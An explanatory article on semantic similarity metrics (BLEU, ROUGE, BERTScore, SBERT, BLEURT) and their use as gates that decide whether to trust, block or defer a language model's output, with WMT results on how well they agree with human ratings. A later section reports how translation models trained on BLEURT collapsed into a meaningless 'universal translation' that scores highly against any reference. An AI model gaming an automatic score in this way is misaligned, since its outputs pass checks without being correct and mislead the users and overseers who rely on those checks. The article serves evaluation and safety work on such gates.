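# Semantic similarity scores such as BLEURT and SBERT as signals for trusting a language model's output

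## How the scores are computed and how a score becomes a decision

A semantic similarity score estimates how close two texts are in meaning. Researchers developed these scores to test systems that produce text, such as machine translators and summarizers. People write a good translation or summary once, and a program then compares every new output with it. The older scores, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and word sequences that two texts share. BERTScore, SBERT and BLEURT, which date from 2019 and 2020, use neural networks instead, so they can rate two sentences as close in meaning even if the sentences share almost no words.

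Large language models have given these scores a second use. A language model writes fluently whether or not it is right, so whoever runs one has to decide, for each output, whether to show it to the user, hold it back, or send the question to a larger model or a person. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, argue that similarity scores can be used to make this decision as well as to grade systems afterwards. This is harder than grading a system, because errors in individual scores largely average out over a test of thousands of sentences, while a decision about one output depends on a single score.

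### Counting shared words

Both older scores start from the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. "The car was repaired" contains the 2-grams "the car", "car was" and "was repaired". Take an output, which the literature calls the candidate, and a reference, meaning a text that people wrote or approved. Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate:

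$$P_n = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the candidate}} \qquad R_n = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

BLEU builds on precision. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain the two safeguards it needs. A system could earn perfect precision by repeating a safe word, since every word of "the the the the" occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips each count at the number of times the n-gram appears in the reference, which cuts that candidate's precision from 4/4 to 1/4. A system could also play safe by writing very little, so a brevity penalty lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference. If $p_n$ is the clipped precision, $c$ the candidate's length and $r$ the reference's length, then

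$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \times \left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_N\right)^{1/N}$$

The first factor is the brevity penalty, which is 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference. The second is the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to $N$ words, where $N$ is usually 4.

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, turned to recall, for summaries. ROUGE-N is simply $R_n$. ROUGE-L drops fixed-length runs and looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $l$ words, then $P = l/c$, $R = l/r$, and

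$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Some implementations weight recall more heavily. For example, *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which describes the scoring for a collection of image captions, gives 1.2 as the usual value of $\beta$.

A small example exposes the weakness of all this counting. Let the reference be "the car was repaired". The candidate "the automobile got fixed" means the same and shares one word, "the", so precision and recall are both 1/4 and ROUGE-L F1 is 0.25. The candidate "the car was not repaired" means the opposite. All four reference words appear in it in order, so recall is 4/4, precision is 4/5, and F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8 = 0.89. The other overlap scores put the two candidates in the same order or fail to separate them:

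| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU, N = 2 | BLEU, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the automobile got fixed | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| the car was not repaired | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column arise because neither candidate shares a run of four words with the reference. BLEU takes a geometric mean of the precisions, so one zero precision makes the whole score zero. Papineni et al. designed BLEU for whole test sets, where it adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing, and zeros are rare. Scoring a single sentence requires a smoothed variant, and so does deciding whether to trust a single output.

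### Comparing embeddings

The neural scores replace words by embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that represents a word or a text, and a network learns it in such a way that items of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. BERTScore and SBERT both take their vectors from BERT, a network that Google released in 2018, and both use the cosine. People confuse them for that reason, but they compute different things.

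BERTScore works word by word. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, run each text through BERT, which returns one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word). The vector depends on the context, so "bank" beside a river gets a different one from "bank" on a high street. Each token then pairs up with the most similar token of the other text. Let the reference have $r$ tokens and the candidate $c$ tokens, and write $\cos_{ij}$ for the cosine between the vectors of reference token $i$ and candidate token $j$. Then

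$$R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_{j}\, \cos_{ij} \qquad P = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \max_{i}\, \cos_{ij} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall measures how well the candidate covers the reference, and precision measures how much of the candidate has a counterpart in the reference. Both work as they do for n-grams, except that matches are graded instead of yes or no. Zhang and colleagues motivate graded matching with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU ranks the wrong sentence, "people like visiting places abroad", above "consumers prefer imported cars" because it also starts with "people like". An optional step gives rare words more weight than common ones, based on how many of the test set's reference sentences contain each word.

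SBERT, short for Sentence-BERT, gives a whole text one vector. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, average BERT's token vectors into a single vector of fixed length, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of their two vectors. Averaging alone works badly, so they also retrained the network. They fed it pairs of sentences from two collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, with a million pairs between them, which carry the labels entailment, contradiction or neutral. The same network turned each sentence into a vector, $u$ and $v$, and a small classifier on top predicted the label:

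$$o = \text{softmax}\big(W_t\,(u,\, v,\, |u - v|)\big)$$

Here $|u - v|$ is the element-by-element difference of the vectors, in absolute value, $W_t$ is a table of weights, and the softmax function turns the result into three probabilities. Training used errors in the predicted label to adjust both the network and $W_t$. After one pass through the data, Reimers and Gurevych discarded the classifier and kept the vectors.

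They then checked the cosines against human ratings of similarity on seven test sets. The average rank correlation, times 100, was 74.89 for SBERT and 54.81 for plain averaged BERT vectors. Averages of GloVe vectors, an older kind of embedding that ignores context, reached 61.32. SBERT's performance therefore comes mostly from the retraining, and a score that averages vectors from an unmodified BERT is a poor substitute, even if it is called SBERT. Soiffer and colleagues, for example, list the multilingual BERT Base model as their "SBERT" and cite the original BERT paper for it.

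Keeping one vector per text makes large searches much faster. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, a network that takes in both sentences together has to process about 50 million pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych put at 65 hours on one graphics processor. SBERT needs 10,000 passes, which take about five seconds, and computing the cosines afterwards takes almost no time. The disadvantage is that SBERT has to fit everything in a text into one vector before comparing it with another. In a test on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, SBERT nearly matched a BERT model that took in both texts at once (rank correlations of 74.13 and 74.84) when training had covered the same topics. On a topic left out of training, SBERT's correlation fell to 50.65 and the BERT model's to 57.23. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the wider gap to the BERT model's ability to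 compare the two sentences word by word.

BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) is a joint model. It uses a BERT network that takes a reference and a candidate together and returns one number, which predicts the rating a person would give the candidate. The network learned to predict these ratings from human ratings of translations.

### What negation does to an embedding score

With "the car was repaired" as the reference, BERTScore should handle "the automobile got fixed" well, since "automobile" lies close to "car" and "fixed" close to "repaired". Its score for "the car was not repaired" is less reassuring. Suppose the four shared words match perfectly and the closest match for "not" has a cosine of 0.5. Recall is then 1, precision is 4.5/5 = 0.9, and F1 is 0.95, which is higher than the ROUGE-L score. The actual score would be lower, because BERT would give "repaired" a somewhat different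 vector after "not", but the size of the drop would have to be measured. On the same assumptions, adding "not" to an otherwise matching answer would lower precision by only 0.01 if the answer were fifty words long.

SBERT may not give contradictory sentences a low cosine, although its training on many contradictory pairs should help. The classifier used in training combined the two sentence vectors through the weights $W_t$, and it could separate contradictions from entailments without making the cosines of contradictory pairs low. Users of SBERT take only the cosine and have no access to the classifier.

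The closest measured result comes from *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2019), which took 300 sentences from MultiNLI and tested how well each score ranks other sentences by their logical relation to the original (contradiction, neutral or entailment). The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.216 for BLEU, 0.255 for ROUGE and 0.744 for RoBERTa, a successor of BERT that the team had fine-tuned on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The paper's captions and body disagree about which of two tables holds this experiment. If it is the other table, the figures are 0.472, 0.528 and 0.718, and the three still rank in the same order.

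This is decent evidence that a score learned from human ratings separates contradiction from agreement far better than word counting. It is weaker evidence about BERTScore or SBERT, because the model in the experiment is more like BLEURT, and contradictions in MultiNLI take many forms besides an added "not". Even the 0.744 leaves a good number of pairs in the wrong order, and a system that has to catch the one reversed sentence in a medical or legal answer can't treat a high similarity score as proof that two texts agree.

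### What to compare an output with

Every score so far compares two texts. In the classic setting, one of them is a reference, so the comparison is possible only in testing, on questions for which somebody has already written a good answer. Once a system is in use, there is no reference, because users ask questions they don't have the answers to. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) therefore assign comparisons with a known answer to the period before deployment, and name two kinds of check that can run when a model writes its output.

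One way to score an output is to compare it with a source document, such as the article being summarized or the manual a support bot is supposed to answer from. This doesn't require a known correct answer. A high score suggests that the output stays close to the document. If the document is wrong, a faithful output will be wrong too, and the method can't be used when the model answers a question without a document.

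The other is to compare the output with further outputs for the same question. A developer can ask the same model several times with some randomness in its choice of words, or ask several different models. Given $n$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and any similarity score $\text{sim}$, the agreement score of one output is its average similarity to the rest:

$$A(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \text{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

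Any of the scores above can serve as $\text{sim}$. Bouchard and Chauhan use BERTScore F1, BLEURT and the cosine of sentence embeddings, with 15 extra answers per question from the same model, but note that fewer are enough in practice. Soiffer and colleagues instead take one answer from each of several small models and use the highest agreement score in the group as the signal. The comparison requires no reference, document or access to the model's internals, so it works with models available only through a company's API. Generating the extra outputs costs money and, unless they run in parallel, takes more time.

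Using agreement as a signal assumes that a model that has learned the answer will repeat it in different words, while a model that is guessing will give a different answer each time. This assumption can fail, since a model may repeat the same mistake fifteen times, and several models may have learned it from the same web pages. Agreement measures consistency, and only experiments can show how well consistency tracks truth. Soiffer and colleagues expect agreement to be unreliable for code, where two pieces can look alike although only one runs, and for creative writing, where the outputs that agree may be the bland ones.

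The choice of similarity score also matters here. Suppose three models answer a question about a garage bill with the three sentences from the worked example. With ROUGE-L F1 as the similarity, "the car was repaired" scores 0.25 against the paraphrase and 0.89 against the negated sentence, so its agreement score is 0.57. The negated sentence gets 0.56, and the paraphrase gets only 0.24 even though it supports the first answer. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, so the contradiction raises the first answer's agreement score more than the paraphrase does.

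### The gate and its threshold

A score becomes a decision through a gate, a rule with a threshold $t$: accept the output if its score $s$ is at least $t$, and otherwise do something else. The something else may be to block the output, to put it in a queue for a human reviewer, or to pass the question to a larger model. Passing it on is called deferral, and a system that tries small models first and defers the hard questions is a cascade. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, write the rule as

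$$r(x) = \begin{cases} 1\ \text{(defer)} & \text{if } s(x) < t \\ 0\ \text{(keep)} & \text{if } s(x) \ge t \end{cases}$$

In a cascade, the budget can determine the threshold $t$. If the small model costs $c_1$ per question, the large one costs $c_2$, and the gate defers a share $D$ of the questions to the large model, the average cost per question is $c_1 + D\,c_2$. With costs of 1 and 10 and a deferral rate of 30 percent, the average is 4, compared with 10 for sending every question directly to the large model. A developer who can spend an average of 4 per question raises $t$ until the gate defers 30 percent of the questions.

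When the aim is to block bad outputs, the threshold depends on whether it is worse to let a wrong answer through or to block a right one. Developers normally have people grade a sample of outputs and choose the threshold that does best on it. They then have to test the threshold on other outputs, because it looks better than it is on the data used to choose it. Bouchard and Chauhan choose the threshold on one part of their graded answers and report results on the part they held out.

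A threshold doesn't carry over from one score to another, because the scales differ. Zhang and colleagues found that raw BERTScore values occupy a narrow band, so they offer a rescaled version, $(s - b)/(1 - b)$, where $b$ is the average score of a million pairs of random, unrelated sentences. If $b$ were 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 would become 0.5. Rescaling leaves the order of outputs unchanged, but a threshold of 0.85 would accept this output on the raw scale and reject it on the new one. Bouchard and Chauhan rescale cosine similarity to $(\cos + 1)/2$ so that it runs from 0 to 1, and a cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.9. Scores from the version of BLEURT they use can fall slightly outside that range. A threshold such as 0.8 therefore means little without the name of the score, the model behind it and the kind of text.

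### Measuring how well a gate works

Here, an output is positive if the gate accepts it, so a false positive is a wrong output that gets through. The false positive rate is the share of all wrong outputs that the gate accepts, and the true positive rate is the share of all right outputs that it accepts. In work on detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported content), a flagged output is often the positive instead, so a false positive is a good answer that the gate stopped.

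Suppose a model gives 80 right and 20 wrong outputs, and a gate accepts 60 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. The gate's true positive rate is 75 percent and its false positive rate is 20 percent. Of the 64 accepted outputs, 60 are right, so accuracy among accepted outputs is 94 percent, up from 80 percent without the gate. If the same gate, with the same rates, is used on a weaker model that gives 20 right and 80 wrong outputs, it accepts 15 right outputs and 16 wrong ones, and accuracy among accepted outputs is 48 percent. The gate distinguishes right from wrong outputs equally well in both cases, but it has more wrong outputs to stop in the second, so a user who relies on the accepted outputs is wrong about half the time.

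Accuracy among accepted outputs is the figure closest to what a user experiences. Bouchard and Chauhan plot it for thresholds from 0 to 0.9. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 28 percent of the factual questions in NQ-Open correctly, but among answers that scored at least 0.6 on Bouchard and Chauhan's best consistency check, 63 percent were correct. A gate can reach near-perfect accuracy by accepting almost nothing, so this accuracy should always be reported with the share of outputs the gate accepts.

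Both rates change with the threshold. A strict gate has a low false positive rate but also a low true positive rate. To judge a score apart from any one threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) or ROC-AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that perfectly separates right from wrong outputs has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs, so rescaling a score doesn't change it, and a developer can't choose a threshold from it alone.

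A cascade needs a different measure, one that reflects the quality of the whole system after the large model has answered the deferred questions. Gupta and colleagues use the deferral curve, which plots the average quality of the final outputs against the deferral rate at each threshold. At a rate of 0 the small model answers everything, and at 1 the large model does. The area under this curve is called the AUC-DF.

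The range of AUC-DF values a signal can achieve depends on the dataset. Suppose the small model answers 70 percent of questions correctly and the large one 80 percent, because the large model corrects 15 of every 100 answers and gets 5 wrong that the small model had right. Deferring at random moves quality along a straight line from 0.70 to 0.80, so the area is 0.75. An ideal signal defers the 15 first, which raises quality to 0.85, above the large model on its own, and defers the 5 last, for an area of 0.8375. Every real signal that beats chance on this task falls between these two areas, so a gain of two or three hundredths can be a large part of the possible improvement. An area of 0.80 may be excellent on one dataset and worse than chance on another, so the useful comparison is with random deferral on the same data.

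### Entailment models and LLM judges

Besides similarity scores, there are two other ways to get a number for a gate. The first is an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts and returns the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Reimers and Gurevych trained SBERT on the same three labels, but an entailment model keeps the classifier and uses its output as the result. This gives it a clear advantage on negation, since "the car was not repaired" contradicts "the car was repaired". Kané and colleagues trained such a model on MultiNLI and measured 90.6 percent accuracy on held-out pairs.

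Entailment has a direction, while cosine similarity is symmetric. "Anna repaired the car on Monday" implies "the car was repaired", but not the reverse. This suits a check against a source document, where the question is whether the document implies the output. To compare several outputs with each other, Bouchard and Chauhan run an entailment model in both directions on each pair and average the two contradiction probabilities. An output's score is 1 minus the mean of these averages over all the other outputs, which makes it an agreement score based on non-contradiction instead of similarity. Another method, semantic entropy, groups outputs that imply each other and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Among the checks that compare repeated answers, those built on an entailment model tended to do best in Bouchard and Chauhan's experiments, though the ranking varied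 by dataset, and plain cosine similarity did very well on one set of multiple-choice science questions. Bouchard and Chauhan advise against entailment models, BERTScore and BLEURT for applications that must respond quickly, because all three add delay.

An LLM judge is a language model told to grade an answer, which may be its own or another model's. In Bouchard and Chauhan's version, the judge gets the question and the proposed answer and must reply that the answer is correct (scored 1), that it is incorrect (0), or that it is not sure (0.5). A judge can draw on what it knows about the world, so unlike an agreement score, it could in principle catch a mistake that every output shares. However, three possible scores allow very few distinct thresholds for accepting an answer.

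On Bouchard and Chauhan's six question sets, the judges did clearly worse than the consistency checks. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance, while semantic entropy, converted to a confidence score, reached 0.88. The judges were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which their makers have long since replaced, and Bouchard and Chauhan expect that newer models or other prompts may do better. The result is good evidence against asking a weak model for a one-word verdict on arithmetic, but we can infer little from it about a judge built on a current model.

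## BLEURT and BLEU compared with human ratings of translations

Researchers have tested similarity scores against human judgment most thoroughly in machine translation. WMT, the field's main annual conference, runs a contest for these scores. People rate thousands of machine translations, each entrant's score rates the same ones, and the organizers measure how well the two agree. Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT on human ratings from earlier contests and tested it on later ones. The results show how much a score improves when it is trained on human ratings instead of counting words, as BLEU does, and how reliable even the better score is on a single translation.

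### How BLEURT learns to rate a translation

The name stands for "Bilingual Evaluation Understudy with Representations from Transformers", which is BLEU's full name with part of BERT's attached. When BERT takes in the reference and the candidate together, it returns a vector for each token and one more, $v$, for a special token at the front, which can represent the pair as a whole. The predicted rating is a weighted sum of the entries of $v$ plus a constant:

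$$\hat{y} = W v + b$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and BERT's parameters to minimize the average squared difference between the predicted and human ratings.

A score trained on human ratings can learn to measure whatever raters care about, including grammar and fluency. But human ratings are expensive, and a network trained on only a few thousand of them may fail on text unlike the examples it was trained on. Sellam and colleagues therefore trained BLEURT in three steps.

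The first stage is BERT's ordinary training, in which the network learns to fill in missing words in English text. Sellam and colleagues started from the version Google had published.

BLEURT's second training step uses 1.8 million Wikipedia passages as references and about 6.5 million candidates made by altering those passages automatically. Mask-filling blanks out up to 15 words, either scattered or in a row, and has BERT fill the gaps, which produces a fluent sentence that may have a different meaning. Back-translation uses a translation model to put a sentence into another language and back, which usually produces a paraphrase and sometimes a realistic translation error. In about 30 percent of the altered sentences, the program also deletes a random number of words, up to the full length of the sentence, so that BLEURT learns about truncated and empty outputs.

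Nobody could rate 6.5 million pairs by hand, so programs supplied the labels, nine for each pair. Three of them are older scores, namely BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. Another four measure how probable a translation model finds it that one sentence is the round-trip translation of the other. If $z$ is the original, $\tilde{z}$ the altered sentence and $|\tilde{z}|$ its length in tokens, one of these labels is

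$$\tau = \frac{\log P(\tilde{z} \mid z)}{|\tilde{z}|}$$

Dividing by length keeps long sentences from looking improbable just because they are long. The other three labels of this kind swap the two sentences, replace French with German as the language in between, or do both. The eighth label holds the three probabilities from an entailment model, and the ninth records whether the pair came from back-translation or mask-filling. BLEURT learned to predict all nine labels at once. After this step, it roughly imitates earlier metrics and an entailment model, but it has not yet trained on any human ratings. The entailment label should help most with negation.

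The third step is fine-tuning on human ratings. It is short, at 40,000 training steps after 800,000 in the second step.

### Agreement with raters from 2017 to 2019

Sellam and colleagues tested BLEURT on news translations into English from three WMT contests. For each year, they trained only on ratings from earlier years, which gave them 5,360 ratings for the 2017 test, 9,492 for 2018 and 147,691 for 2019.

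They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at pairs of translations. A pair is concordant if the score and the raters put the two translations in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{concordant} + \text{discordant}}$$

Suppose raters give three translations 90, 60 and 30 points, and a score gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. The score reverses the first two and gets the other two pairs right, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If $p$ is the share of pairs in the right order, then $\tau = p - (1 - p)$, and so

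$$p = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

A tau of 0 therefore means the order is right half the time, and a tau of 0.33 means it is right two times in three. The table gives the average tau over seven source languages, with $p$ in brackets.

| Score | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU on single sentences | 0.324 (66%) | 0.228 (61%) | 0.227 (61%) |
| BERTScore, best version | 0.580 (79%) | 0.329 (66%) | 0.320 (66%) |
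| BLEURT | 0.625 (81%) | 0.356 (68%) | 0.338 (67%) |

The best version of BERTScore used RoBERTa. On the same BERT network that BLEURT uses, BERTScore reached only 0.533, 0.310 and 0.300, so training on ratings helps more than it appears from the table.

The results differ between years mainly because the human ratings differ in reliability. In 2017 the organizers collected 15 scores for each translation, which made the ratings almost perfectly repeatable, while the 2018 and 2019 ratings were noisier. Even a perfect metric would disagree with noisy ratings on many pairs. BLEURT's 68 percent in 2018 therefore probably understates its accuracy, and its 81 percent in 2017 is the better estimate for news translations of that period. BLEURT misordered 19 percent of pairs in 2017, compared with 34 percent for BLEU. In 2018 the gap was smaller, with 32 percent misordered by BLEURT and 39 percent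 by BLEU.

WMT's official measure for 2018 and 2019 has the same formula as tau, but it compares translations of the same sentence and leaves out pairs that raters scored less than 25 points apart on a 100-point scale. Even on the clearer pairs that remain, BLEURT averaged only 0.381 in 2018 and 0.336 in 2019, which means it put 69 and 67 percent of them in the right order. In 2019 the best BERTScore scored the same as BLEURT. The hardest case was German to English in 2019, where BLEU put 53 percent of the pairs in the right order, BLEURT 58 percent and BERTScore 60 percent.

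Pairs of translations of similar quality lower tau, but a gate that only has to stop very bad outputs doesn't need to order them, so it may do better than the percentages above. However, a gate applies one fixed threshold to different sentences, so a given score has to mean the same thing for all of them. The Pearson correlation, which WMT used in 2017, comes closer to testing this because it measures how well a straight line through the scores predicts the ratings. It was 0.475 for BLEU, 0.768 for the best BERTScore and 0.818 for BLEURT. BLEU therefore accounts for 23 percent of the variation in ratings (the square of its correlation), the best BERTScore for 59 percent and BLEURT for 67 percent. Even in the year with the cleanest ratings, BLEURT left a third of the variation unexplained, which makes it a weak basis for deciding about a single translation.

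### Better translators and other kinds of text

Translation systems improve from year to year, so a score trained on old ratings is later used on translations that are better than most of those in its training data. Sellam and colleagues call this quality drift and simulated it with the 2017 data. They sorted the translations into ten equal bins by human rating, from $B = 1$ for the worst to $B = 10$ for the best, and drew training examples with probability $1/B^{\alpha}$ and test examples with probability $1/(11-B)^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$ the training and test sets are similar in quality. At $\alpha = 3$ a translation from the best bin has a one in a thousand chance of entering the training set, which shrinks to 11.9 percent of its full size, about 640 ratings.

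Every score agreed less with the raters as the test set contained more good translations, since it's harder to rank several good translations than to tell good from bad. The skewed training set most hurt a BLEURT that had skipped the second training step, which uses 6.5 million synthetic pairs. That version fell below BERTScore at $\alpha = 1$ and below BLEU from $\alpha = 1.5$, while the full BLEURT held up until the most extreme setting, $\alpha = 3$. The synthetic pairs therefore make the score usable on better translations than those it learned from. They also help when ratings are scarce. On Chinese to English in 2017, they raised the tau of a smaller BLEURT by 7.4 points on a 100-point scale, while the largest gain in 2018 and 2019, when there were more ratings, was 2.1 points.

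A second test applied BLEURT outside translation, to WebNLG, a contest for systems that turn a few database facts, about a building or an artist for example, into a short description. People had rated 4,677 sentence pairs from nine systems for meaning, grammar and fluency. A plain BERT model needed about a third of these ratings to beat BLEU, BERTScore and the other older scores on most of the tasks, and it still lagged on meaning. BLEURT with the synthetic training was competitive after 836 rated pairs. With the synthetic training and the translation ratings, but no WebNLG ratings, it was about as good as BERTScore. Someone who applies BLEURT to a new kind of text without collecting new ratings should therefore expect it to perform about as well as BERTScore, without the lead it has in translation.

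Sellam and colleagues also tested which of the nine labels matter by training with one label alone or with all but one. BERTScore, entailment and the back-translation labels helped, while BLEU and ROUGE made the final score worse. A network trained to predict BLEU learns to give weight to shared words, and training on human ratings then has to partly reverse this. They still kept BLEU and ROUGE, because word overlap might match human ratings better on some future task.

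### Text that scores well against any reference

All of these tests score translations whose makers were not aiming at BLEURT. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, examined what happens when a translator trains to get the highest score it can. They first trained translation models in the usual way, by raising the probability of the human translation. Then they switched to minimum risk training. For each source sentence the model proposes 12 candidate translations, the chosen score rates each against the reference, and training moves probability toward the candidates with high scores. In symbols, training minimizes

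$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y)} \; \sum_{\hat{y} \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta)\; \Delta(\hat{y}, y)$$

where $x$ is a source sentence, $y$ its reference, $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ the set of candidates, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\Delta$ a penalty that is small when the score is high. Suppose there are two candidates with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and BLEURT scores of 0.6 and 0.9. The expected score is 0.69, and swapping the probabilities raises it to 0.81. Nothing in the formula checks whether the second candidate translates the source.

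Yan and colleagues did this with BLEURT-20, a later, multilingual version of BLEURT, in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. The table shows how much four scores changed from the start of this second training phase to the point where BLEURT peaked. COMET also learned from human ratings, and it takes in the source sentence as well as the reference. A fall of more than 100 percent means that the score dropped below zero.

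| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100.0% | −107.5% | −435.0% |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −95.1% | −349.4% |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −21.4% | −8.0% |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | −0.5% | +2.6% |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | −0.8% | +12.0% |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | −0.6% | +1.0% |

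For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, the English-to-German model wrote nearly the same German text instead of a translation. The text is a garbled hotel review that praises the location and the helpful staff. It appeared 689 times, and a copy that differs by one capital letter appeared another 386 times. The review gets a BLEURT score of 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the single letter "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation. They also measured the entropy of the model's outputs, which was 6.58 bits, the same as if it chose evenly among about 96 sentences. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, which is what 3,003 different sentences give.

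The collapse was cheap. BLEURT peaked after 5,750 steps of the second phase, while the ordinary training before it had taken 163,000.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the translator's training data, which contains many such reviews. The model could easily write them, and BLEURT didn't penalize them. The researchers suspect that BLEURT's own training data has a similar bias, but they didn't test this. The translator's data can't be the whole explanation, because the German-to-English translator was trained on the same texts and didn't collapse. BLEURT-20 is probably less reliable on German and Chinese output than on English.

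BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, had the same weakness as BLEURT. Translation models trained on it collapsed in five of the six directions, and one of them wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. A model trained on a recall version of BARTScore learned endings that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. Training on BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable because the models could barely raise those scores, and BERTScore rose by less than one percent in every direction. Training on COMET raised the COMET score by 13 percent in English to German and lowered BLEU by 15 percent, but the drop in BLEU may only mean that the translations used different words from the references. Yan and colleagues had no human raters, so they could recognize a defect only when other scores disagreed, and they would have missed a weakness common to all the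 scores.

They tried two remedies. The first mixes the old training objective back in, $\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}$, where the second term rewards the model for predicting the words of the reference. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore held steady while the learned scores rose. The second remedy trains on two scores together. Pairing BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET brought the entropy back to 11.55, and the pairing with COMET also raised the COMET score by about 14.5 percent. Both remedies help the translation model but leave BLEURT unchanged, so it would still give the hotel review 0.87.

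This matters for any gate whose score was also used to train the model. The gate's threshold was set when high scores went with good outputs, and training on the score weakens that link. A gate that accepts BLEURT scores of at least 0.8 would pass the hotel review against all three of the references above. An agreement score would be no safer, because a model that answers every question with the same text agrees with itself completely, whichever similarity score is used. Bouchard and Chauhan, for example, compare repeated answers with BLEURT, and their method assumes that nobody has trained the model to score well on it.

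Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, suspected that some of the competing translation systems had been trained on automatic scores, so they repeated their evaluation with only the systems that very probably had not. These were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET's agreement with human raters on which system is better rose from 0.709 to 0.770. The figures for BLEU and BERTScore barely changed, because hardly anyone now trains translation systems on them. COMET's gain is evidence that training on a score makes it less accurate long before the translations become obviously wrong, although the restricted set of systems may also differ in other ways. When a score is used to decide whether to trust a model's output, it is safer to use one that had no role in training the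 model or selecting its outputs.

### Newer learned scores and LLM judges

*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2024 contest, in which most of the translation systems were large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Professional translators and trained raters marked the errors in each passage, counting 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, with a few exceptions. BLEURT-20 came eighth of 26 scores and BLEU came 23rd. BLEURT-20 was trained on ratings from 2015 to 2019, so it did respectably on systems several years newer than its training data, which fits the simulated drift experiment.

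The contest measured agreement at two levels. System-level agreement measures whether the scores and the human ratings lead to the same conclusion about which of two translators is better, with similar certainty. Segment-level agreement measures whether they favor the same one of two translations of a passage, or rate the two as equally good. Only the segment level tests a decision about a single output. The table averages each level over the language pairs in each year's contest. The 2025 figures come from Lavie and colleagues and cover the 14 pairs that had references.

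| Score | Type | 2024 system | 2024 segment | 2025 system | 2025 segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | shared words | 0.663 | 0.515 | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | embeddings | 0.712 | 0.523 | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| YiSi-1 | embeddings | 0.734 | 0.525 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| BLEURT-20 | learned from ratings | 0.821 | 0.550 | – | – |
| COMET-22 | learned from ratings | 0.823 | 0.554 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
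| MetricX, that year's version | learned from ratings | 0.857 | 0.585 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| GEMBA, that year's version | LLM judge | 0.846 | 0.576 | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | – | – | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Control: source text only | learned from ratings | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.509 | 0.193 |

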